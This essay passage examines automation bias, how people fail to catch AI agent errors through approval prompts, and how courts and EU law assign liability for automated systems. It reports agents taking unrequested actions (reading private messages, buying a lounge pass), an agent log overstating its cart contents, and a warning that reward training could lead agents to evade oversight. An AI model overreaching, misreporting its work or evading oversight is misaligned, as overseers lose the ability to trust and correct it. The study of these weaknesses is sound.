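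The maker cannot use the joiner as a protective device, because the robot's control system must perform its safety functions by itself. The maker also cannot expect the joiner to watch the robot all day, because the ergonomic rules call for manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Machines with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, communicate their planned actions and the reasons for them to operators. Whether that duty covers a robot with a frozen model depends on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving".

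Under these rules, the robot should alert the person when something is wrong, including when danger is impending. This works for a blocked path. But a model that mistakes solvent for water detects no danger and sends no alert, so the joiner keeps working.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. These duties will cover an office agent sold for ranking job applicants, but not one that only buys packaging, nor the model that steers the workshop robot.

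Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such frameworks list what overseers must do, with little attention to whether they realistically can. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could lead an agent to evade oversight.

### What automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or inaction without adequate checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of error:

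- **Commission error:** someone acts on a wrong output. The robot reports that a jar holds water, and the joiner pours it out beside the heater.
- **Omission error:** someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. The robot puts solvent above the heater without an alert, and the joiner never looks.

Over-trust is a mistaken belief that a system is more reliable than it is. Automation bias is a behaviour, and people can show it even when they doubt the system. Someone who has lost a skill may check a system's output carefully and still not recognise a mistake. Negligence is a legal judgement that a person took too little care, and courts have had to decide when relying on automation is negligent.

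### The founding experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on automation bias in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students each completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

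The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid also gave six instructions that conflicted with the gauges or map. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, or 65%, and almost a quarter of the group followed all six.

The aid was still worth having, since students who used it responded correctly to about 89% of events, against 84% for those without it. They had not simply over-trusted it, since they guessed that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They also reported trying as hard as the students without it. Their beliefs about the aid did play some part, because students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors.

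Professional pilots did no better in a related test. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine in a simulator after a false fire message. Afterwards they said such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Goddard and colleagues (2012) later systematically reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction. According to a summary on the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), wrong advice from clinical decision software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. If 20 in 100 clinicians would have erred without the software, about 25 would err when it gave wrong advice. The 26% is a relative increase in errors, so it can't be compared with Skitka's 65%, which is how often people followed a wrong instruction.

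### Experiments with current AI systems

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. The researchers had inserted serious errors into some of its suggestions. Physicians who received the flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training did not remove the problem, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced it.

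The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a mistake when the correction took extra work. An employee who supervises the office agent is in the same position, because approving an email takes one click, while rejecting it may mean rewriting it.

Not every study finds that people defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. However, participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, whereas a person supervising an agent usually sees its choice first and may never form their own opinion. The experiment also tested only commission errors, so it cannot show what people miss when an AI system gives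 no warning.

### How people approve agents' actions

The best evidence on agents comes from approval prompts, in which the agent asks a person before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness.

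Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approvals with that check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. But the decline over a session fits what other researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

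Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people with no professional software background, a group more like the office agent's users. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these unrequested actions. Some were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport, which 88% of participants allowed. Excluding that call, the share was still 32%.

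In another version, an AI model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven excessive actions, but participants still approved 46% of them.

Yan's participants failed about four times in ten and Anthropic's testers nearly nine times in ten, while SIL 1 allows one failure in ten. The comparison is rough because not every excessive action was dangerous, but neither result would justify treating a supervisor as a protective device.

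Some users stop requiring approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

New users of Anthropic's coding agent approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked odd, which is sensible if they can recognise what is odd.

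### Why general-purpose agents are harder to supervise

The first difficulty is pace. If an agent takes n actions an hour and the supervisor can spend m minutes of that hour on approvals, the time for each is:

t = 60 × m / n seconds

| Actions per hour | Supervisor does nothing else | Supervisor can spare 10 minutes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 120 | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
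| 600 | 6 seconds | 1 second |

Suppose the office agent takes 120 actions an hour. An employee who can spare ten minutes an hour to review them has five seconds for each, which is not enough to read an email to a supplier. With five such agents, the employee would have one second per action. Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 actions, or roughly 8 seconds each. At that speed, reviewing one agent's actions would take 16 minutes of every hour, and the employee would still let many bad actions through.

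More time may not solve the problem, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, calls earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias ambiguous.

The second difficulty is that the supervisor has no fixed procedure to compare the agent's actions with. The palletiser's operator knows which carton comes next, and anyone can see when the arm misplaces it. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right. But the employee supervising the office agent often has only the agent's own account of its work.

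In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant asked an agent to put a pizza and side dishes in an online shopping cart. The log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. On another task, calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. All 12 participants worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with agents.

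Third, the supervisor may know less about the task than the agent does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. An employee who asks the office agent to compare contracts under foreign law is probably closer to the inexperienced readers.

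Experts can also lose their skills when they delegate work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", which Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is to take over when it fails. An employee who has left supplier negotiations to an agent for two years may no longer notice a bad price.

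### Designing better supervision

The best reply is that these results show the effects of badly designed supervision. A company could train its supervisors, ask them to approve fewer, more important decisions, and test them with planted errors.

Some evidence supports asking people to approve whole plans instead of individual actions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans. But users may reject a plan because it is inconvenient, and the figure does not show that they catch dangerous ones.

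A plan can also leave out the dangerous detail. If the workshop robot announces that it will "clear the bench", the joiner has no reason to object, even if the robot is going to put an open tin on the shelf above the heater. The robot should therefore name objects and places when it announces what it will do, although the announcement will still be wrong if the robot has mistaken solvent for water.

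Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. Yan let a third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These participants saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than those asked to approve every action. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules and approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the participants who saw fewer prompts did not read them more critically.

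A clearer display may not improve accuracy either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Asking people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's looks more promising. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The employee could enter the highest acceptable price before the office agent shows its chosen supplier, and ordinary code could then flag any order above that price.

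Training can reduce one kind of automation error without reducing the other. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Students who received ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong prompts. Those who were taught about automation bias and its two errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer, but missed as many unannounced events as the others. Adding a second person made no difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" with each instruction. A maker who puts "please check carefully" on the workshop robot's screen should therefore expect it to have little effect.

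Planted errors could keep supervisors alert and measure how many errors they catch. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. The office agent could occasionally show the employee a false payment request that the bank would never execute. If the employee catches 29 of these in a row, the arithmetic used for safety functions gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about one in ten errors of that kind.

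The agent experiments used planted errors to test how well supervisors catch mistakes, so they do not show how much planting errors would improve supervision. The results also apply only to errors like the planted ones. For example, an employee who always catches a payment to an unknown account may still miss a binding promise in a polite email.

Supervisors can also do much of their work before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that the developers set limits in advance and planned with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing its results. The joiner could likewise lock the solvent away before giving the robot its first command. Nobody would then have to notice an open tin above the heater while busy with another job, though the joiner would still have to think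 of the solvent beforehand.

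## How courts have treated reliance on automation

A joiner who locks the solvent away will still trust the robot with other things, and if one of those goes wrong, a court may have to decide who is responsible. Courts seldom use the term "automation bias", so the relevant cases are those in which someone relied on an automated system, harm or an unfair decision followed, and a court had to assign responsibility.

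These cases include an air collision in Ohio, a prison sentence in Wisconsin, a German credit score and a Canadian airline's chatbot, and they do not form one doctrine. A jury's verdict binds nobody outside its own case. A European court hearing a claim over a workshop accident does not have to follow the American cases, but they are evidence of which facts persuade judges and juries.

### Operators who stopped watching

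An early example is *Brouse v. United States* (1949), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. In July 1947 a US Army fighter flying on autopilot, which the judge called "robot control", hit a small private plane and killed both people in it. The army pilot testified to looking in every direction every 15 seconds, but never saw the other plane and learned of the collision only after returning to base. At 220 miles per hour, the fighter covered almost a mile in 15 seconds.

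The claimants had to show that the army pilot was negligent. The judge held that anyone in charge of a plane under robot control has an "unavoidable" duty to keep a proper and constant lookout, particularly on an established airway, and that the army pilot had failed to do so. The court awarded $9,300 for the death of the small plane's pilot and the loss of the plane, and $10,582.50 for the death of the passenger. Autopilots of that time held a course but could not detect other aircraft, so the army pilot had no reason to expect his to avoid them.

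Seventy years later, a person whose job was to watch an automated car faced criminal charges. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators said the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching television on a phone, Riess and Sottile report in *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment*. The car had detected Herzberg but neither stopped nor alerted Vasquez, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal commentary.

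Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and never faced criminal charges. Because of the plea, no court ruled on whether a person can reasonably be expected to take over immediately after long stretches with nothing to do.

Employers usually pay for their employees' mistakes in civil cases, as the government did for its pilot's mistake in Ohio. The Arizona case was criminal, and it was against the individual. If the workshop robot injured a visitor, a civil court would probably make the joinery pay rather than the employee who gave the command.

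Pilots can reasonably be expected to keep a constant lookout, because a pilot who looks will usually see another plane. But watching the workshop robot would not show the joiner that the jar in its gripper holds solvent. The joiner also bought the robot to be free for other work, and EU machinery rules call for manufacturers to avoid designs that need long periods of monitoring. A court could still blame the joiner for leaving an open tin of solvent on the bench before telling the robot to clear it, since the joiner could have avoided that mistake without knowing the robot's plan.

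The employee who supervises the office agent can check more, because every email is available to read. But reading them all would take up much of the time the agent saves, and courts have not yet said how much checking is enough.

### Suppliers who share the blame

After the crash of American Airlines Flight 965, a court had to divide fault between the airline, whose pilots had relied on a flight computer, and the companies that supplied the computer. In December 1995 the Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The pilots had flown past a navigational beacon and then entered the wrong code into the computer, which turned the plane towards the mountain.

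The victims' families argued that the crew had broken airline policy, including by failing to verify the code for a point on the route before entering it (*In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 1997). The judge ruled that the crew was guilty of wilful misconduct and that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reversed this ruling in *Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines Inc* (1999), holding that a jury had to decide who was at fault (CBS News, *Cali Crash Case Overturned*).

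American then tried to recover part of the $300 million that it and its insurers had paid to victims and their families. It sued Honeywell, which made the flight computer, and Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied the navigation data. American complained that Jeppesen had stored the Cali beacon in a different file from most other beacons. The suppliers replied that the pilots could have reached the beacon's code properly and had made an error.

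The jury found American 75% responsible, Jeppesen 17% and Honeywell 8%, and held that the two suppliers had produced a defective product, according to CBS News' *Jury*. The suppliers' combined 25% share of $300 million would be $75 million, but FlightGlobal reported that later hearings would decide what they had to pay. The jury held the suppliers partly responsible even though the pilots were trained and had a policy of checking codes.

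The office agent also depends on other companies' data. If a business directory listed one packaging firm under another's name and the agent paid the wrong firm with an employee's approval, a court might divide the loss between the customer and the directory's publisher. Judging the employee would be harder than judging the pilots, because no policy told the employee what to verify.

### A car that let its driver look away

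*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns a manufacturer that had evidence of how people misused its product. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural two-lane road in Florida, using Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance functions, when he dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

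The facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, weigh against both the driver, McGee, and the company. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at the car's speed. McGee had also pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45-mile-per-hour limit for that type of road, and accepted that staying in control was the driver's job.

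Other facts weighed against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. The manual said the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let drivers use it on this road. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. McGee often regained access by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict McGee's access.

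Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing in part that McGee's carelessness had caused the crash. Industry guidance for this type of system left the driver to decide when to use it, and the claimants' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted in a car without Autopilot. Bloom refused because an injury can have several legal causes under Florida law, as long as each is substantial, and a jury could find that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to rely on it too much.

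The claimants' main complaints about Autopilot's design were that it worked on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. To show that Tesla could have done better, they said that General Motors already restricted its own system to suitable roads and that federal accident investigators had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers. One of their experts suggested disabling the steering function for a week after three lockouts.

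Bloom's rulings on warnings are relevant to other products too. Tesla argued that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom replied that the question was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. The test is what a reasonable person would think, so it did not matter whether McGee had seen Tesla's publicity. In one commercial, Tesla stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

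The messages on the car's display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not what could happen if they didn't, so Bloom treated them as instructions, not warnings. The manual described the risk of injury and death, but McGee had never read it, which in Florida normally defeats a claim about inadequate warnings. Bloom still let the jury decide because the claimants argued that Tesla had made the manual too hard to reach on the car's touchscreen.

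In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as a sign that the jury agreed with both design complaints.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the net compensation. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M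 Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief the same day, objecting that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt non-standard features.

Other claimants have lost similar cases. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury found for Tesla after a Model S swerved into a kerb and injured its driver. Jurors said afterwards that they blamed distraction because Tesla had warned drivers about the system, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Later that year another California jury found for Tesla in a case over a fatal crash, which the company's lawyers had attributed to "classic human error" (Fortune, 2023).

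In February 2025 a Florida appeal court refused to let a claimant seek punitive damages over Autopilot, which the court considered state of the art. Judge Bloom distinguished that case because its record seemed to contain no evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers, that other manufacturers had avoided them, or that Tesla could have fixed the problem. So the outcome may depend heavily on what claimants can prove about what the manufacturer knew and could have done differently, and warnings alone are an uncertain defence.

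The maker of the workshop robot could easily be in Tesla's position if its manual forbids using the robot with chemicals, its advertising presents the robot as able to do anything in the shop, and the robot fetches solvent whenever someone asks. After a fire, a claimant could argue that the maker set a limit in the manual, knew from its own records that owners ignored it, and did not design the robot to stay within it.

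If the maker instead describes the use as "general assistance in a workshop", the claimant cannot argue that the robot should have enforced a written limit. But the maker also loses its best defence, that the joiner ignored the instructions. Buyers may reasonably expect more from a robot described so broadly, and one of Florida's two tests for a defective design is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

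The other test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. For the solvent fire, the claimant could propose a simple control that stops the gripper from opening near the heater. It would be much harder to propose an alternative design for a danger no engineer had listed, such as an unusual combination of two jobs that are harmless on their own.

### Scores that become decisions

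Judges also rely on automated systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge referred to scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis at high risk of reoffending, and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that this denied him a fair process because the program's maker kept its method secret, so nobody could check the scores.

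In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence that had been challenged over the judge's use of risk scores from the COMPAS program. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine a sentence, and it required written warnings about the program's limits, including that COMPAS had not been developed for sentencing. The court also accepted that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the scores. That is hard to verify, because the judge had seen the scores before passing sentence.

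In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice gave more weight to how people used a credit score in practice. A bank had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision.

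In its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it under the rules on automated decisions if calculating the score did not count as one.

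The Wisconsin and EU courts interpreted different laws, so their rulings do not conflict. But an organisation that relies on *Loomis* can argue that its employee was free to disagree with the system, while under *SCHUFA* a claimant can respond with figures on how often employees did.

A federal court in California has let a related claim against the software company Workday proceed. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its recruitment software. In 2024 the court held that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, because its software allegedly took part in rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether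 the software had discriminated.

Suppose a firm uses the office agent to rank job applicants, and an employee approves each shortlist with one click and always interviews the agent's top five. Under SCHUFA, the ranking would probably count as the decision, despite the click. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved nearly all of its permission prompts, and a similar approval rate for shortlists would be useful evidence for a rejected applicant.

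It is less clear who would have made that decision. SCHUFA calculated its scores for its own business and sold them to many banks, whereas the start-up behind the office agent would normally process applications on the small firm's instructions. So the small firm would probably be responsible for the ranking under data protection law, even if nobody there could explain it.

The firm might argue, as the state could in Wisconsin, that its employee had independent reasons for each choice. That is hard to show if the agent also wrote the application summaries the employee read.

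The EU ruling does not apply to the workshop robot's movements or to an order for packaging, which is not a decision about a person. But a similar question could come up after the solvent fire if the robot had displayed "Clear the bench?" and the joiner had pressed "yes". The joiner would have approved the job without choosing the shelf above the heater, so a court should be slow to treat that answer as consent to the danger.

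### Software that speaks or acts for a firm

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small claims tribunal had to decide whether an airline was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied afterwards, and the airline refused.

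Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning should appeal to judges elsewhere, since a firm could otherwise avoid responsibility for false information by having software deliver it.

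The same reasoning would help a supplier who received false information in an email from the office agent, because the small firm gave the agent its email account and the supplier had no reason to doubt the message. In the workshop, a visitor who drank from a jar because the robot had said it contained water could make a similar argument against the joinery.

A chatbot that gives information is a simpler case than an agent that makes contracts. Suppose the employee asked for a small trial order, but the office agent promised to buy 50,000 euros' worth of boxes. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered contracts between computer programs. After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, the trading program of the firm B2C2 sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. It argued that the traders on the other side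 had made a mistake, which would cancel the contracts if B2C2 had known about it.

A program cannot know about a mistake in the ordinary sense, so the majority asked what its programmer had known or believed. The programmer had set a very high fallback price for when market data was missing, and had not done so to exploit other people's errors. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by cancelling the trades. The judges relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output and it did only what the programmer had laid down.

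No programmer thought about boxes when building the office agent, so a court could look instead at the intention of the employee, who wanted only a trial order, or at the firm's decision to let the agent write to suppliers. Or it could consider only how a reasonable supplier would have understood the email. The firm would then probably have to pay, unless the order was so strange that the supplier should have checked whether it was a mistake.

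### Facts that a general-purpose agent may lack

Judges and juries in these cases could usually compare what happened with something definite, such as a rule or a visible danger, but they will often have less to compare it with when a case involves a general-purpose agent.

| Fact that helped to place responsibility | Earlier case | Workshop robot or office agent |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about what to check | Pilots had to keep a lookout and verify codes | Nobody has written a rule for a task the agent planned itself |
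| A trained operator | Military and airline pilots | A joiner or office employee may have had no training |
| A written limit on use | Tesla's manual restricted the steering function to certain roads | "General assistance" sets almost no limit |
| A danger people could see | A driver had a clear view of a junction for 1,000 feet | Solvent looks like water, and a binding promise can look like a polite email |
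| A correct answer to compare with | Air Canada's own fare rules | There may be no agreed answer to which supplier is best |
| A safer product already on sale | General Motors' road restrictions, according to the claimants | Rivals may have the same weakness |

The maker or owner could close some of these gaps. The maker of the workshop robot could write a limit and build the robot to enforce it. The joinery could train its staff and keep a short list of checks to make before each command. A court might then find it easier to blame anyone who ignored those rules, which gives the maker an interest in writing them. After *Benavides*, though, the maker should not expect a rule in an unread manual to protect it.

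Much of the evidence against Tesla came from the car's own records, including the 23 lockouts and the objects its sensors had detected. In October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned the company for deliberate violations. According to Electrek, Tesla had told the claimants that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it.

The office agent's emails and payments remain as evidence, but there may be no record of the web pages it read before acting. The maker of the workshop robot need not record the planning model's decisions. If the maker keeps no record, the claimant may be able to prove only that the robot moved the tin. The court would then have to rely on the joiner's memory of the command, and the joiner has an interest in how the court apportions blame.

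## Defect and product liability

The last alternative to defining an agent's task before sale is to let a company sell the agent and make the company pay for any harm the agent causes. The EU's new product liability rules take this approach. They should work well for a visitor burned by the workshop robot, but they will do almost nothing for a small firm whose office agent pays a fraudster, because they compensate only individuals and exclude purely financial losses.

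### Software as a product

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The office agent is therefore a product, even though the small firm only rents access to it. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in that software.

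A digital service can be a component of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. One of the directive's examples is a voice-control service. The workshop robot's model is still a component of the robot if it runs on the manufacturer's remote server.

Information is not a product, and there will be disputes over what counts as information. Suppose the robot announces that a jar holds water, and a visitor drinks solvent from it. The maker could argue that information caused the harm. The visitor has the better argument, because the false statement came from running the software, and under the directive software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet applied the new text to such a case.

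### How a court judges a defect

To decide whether a product lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, a court asks what the public at large may expect, regardless of what the injured person believed. It must consider all the circumstances, including nine that the directive lists.

| Circumstance | Example of a question about the workshop robot |
|---|---|
| Presentation, design and instructions | Did the advertising promise help with anything in the shop? |
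| Reasonably foreseeable use | Would owners predictably ask it to tidy away chemicals? |
| Ability to learn or gain features after the sale | Did its stored notes lead it to the shelf above the heater? |
| Foreseeable effect of other products | Could a scheduling agent send it dangerous commands? |
| When the product left the maker's control | Could the maker still update it when the fire started? |
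| Safety requirements | Did it comply with machinery law? |
| Recalls and similar interventions | Had the maker withdrawn this version of the model? |
| Needs of the intended users | Did the design allow for owners with no training in robotics? |
| Failure of a product meant to prevent damage | If the claim concerns the scanner, did it detect the person? |

A court can answer all of these questions even if nobody specified the task before the sale. The maker's engineers had to consider thousands of combinations of objects, actions and places, but the court has to consider only one, and it already knows that the object was solvent and the place was above a heater.

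The concept of a defect also reaches further than the pre-sale rules. It covers the robot's planning model, which falls outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and the office agent, which falls outside machinery law. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, so the maker could not protect itself by writing "check all containers" in the manual. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes a machine's user makes when they lose concentration.

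Complying with safety rules helps a maker defend against a product liability claim, but it is a complete defense only if obeying the law caused the defect.

### What the public may expect of an open-ended product

Judges have long experience of what people may expect from a ladder or a kettle, but almost none with robots that accept any request. They could compare the robot to a new shop assistant, who would probably keep solvent away from a heater but might not recognise solvent in a jam jar. If the robot must do as well as the assistant, it is defective if it leaves solvent by a heater, but perhaps not if the solvent was in a jam jar.

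Whether a product is defective depends on what people are entitled to expect, which is a judgement about what is acceptable. An industry therefore cannot lower the standard just by selling unreliable products, though a maker could argue that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. A court that judged by current performance would expect little, because the best model that Chang and colleagues tested caused harm in about a quarter of their dangerous household scenes. A robot is also not defective merely because a better one exists.

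While these expectations remain unsettled, the maker's description of the product should matter most. A company that advertises a robot for any job in the workshop leads people to expect that the robot can handle the things found there. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database. The first judgments will probably come years after makers have had to choose their designs.

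### Who is liable

The injured person can usually choose between several defendants.

| Defendant | When it is liable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The product is defective, including through a component within its control | The robot's maker |
| Component manufacturer | Its defective component made the product defective | The supplier of the robot's general-purpose model |
| Anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service | The defect relates to the modified part | A dealer that fits a powered cutter |
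| Importer or authorised representative, or a fulfilment company if there is neither | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A company that imports the robot |
| Distributor, and some online marketplaces | It fails to identify a liable company or its own supplier within a month of a request | A shop that sells an unbranded robot |

If two companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies divide the cost between themselves. A model supplier can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions. A small software company can also agree with the robot's maker that the maker will not seek reimbursement from it, but this agreement does not affect the injured person's rights.

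A robot maker's liability for downloaded skills depends on how it presents them. If the maker advertises another company's varnishing skill as a feature of the robot, both companies can be liable for defects in the skill. Merely making it technically possible to install such skills does not make the maker liable for their defects.

If product safety law has a test for substantial modification, the directive uses it. For the workshop robot, that is the machinery test, which does not cover many dangerous software changes. Product safety law has no such test for an office agent that only buys packaging, so the directive's own test applies. Under that test, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must also create a hazard, change the nature of a hazard or increase the risk. Like the AI Act's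 test, the directive's test does not depend on whether the change requires a new guard.

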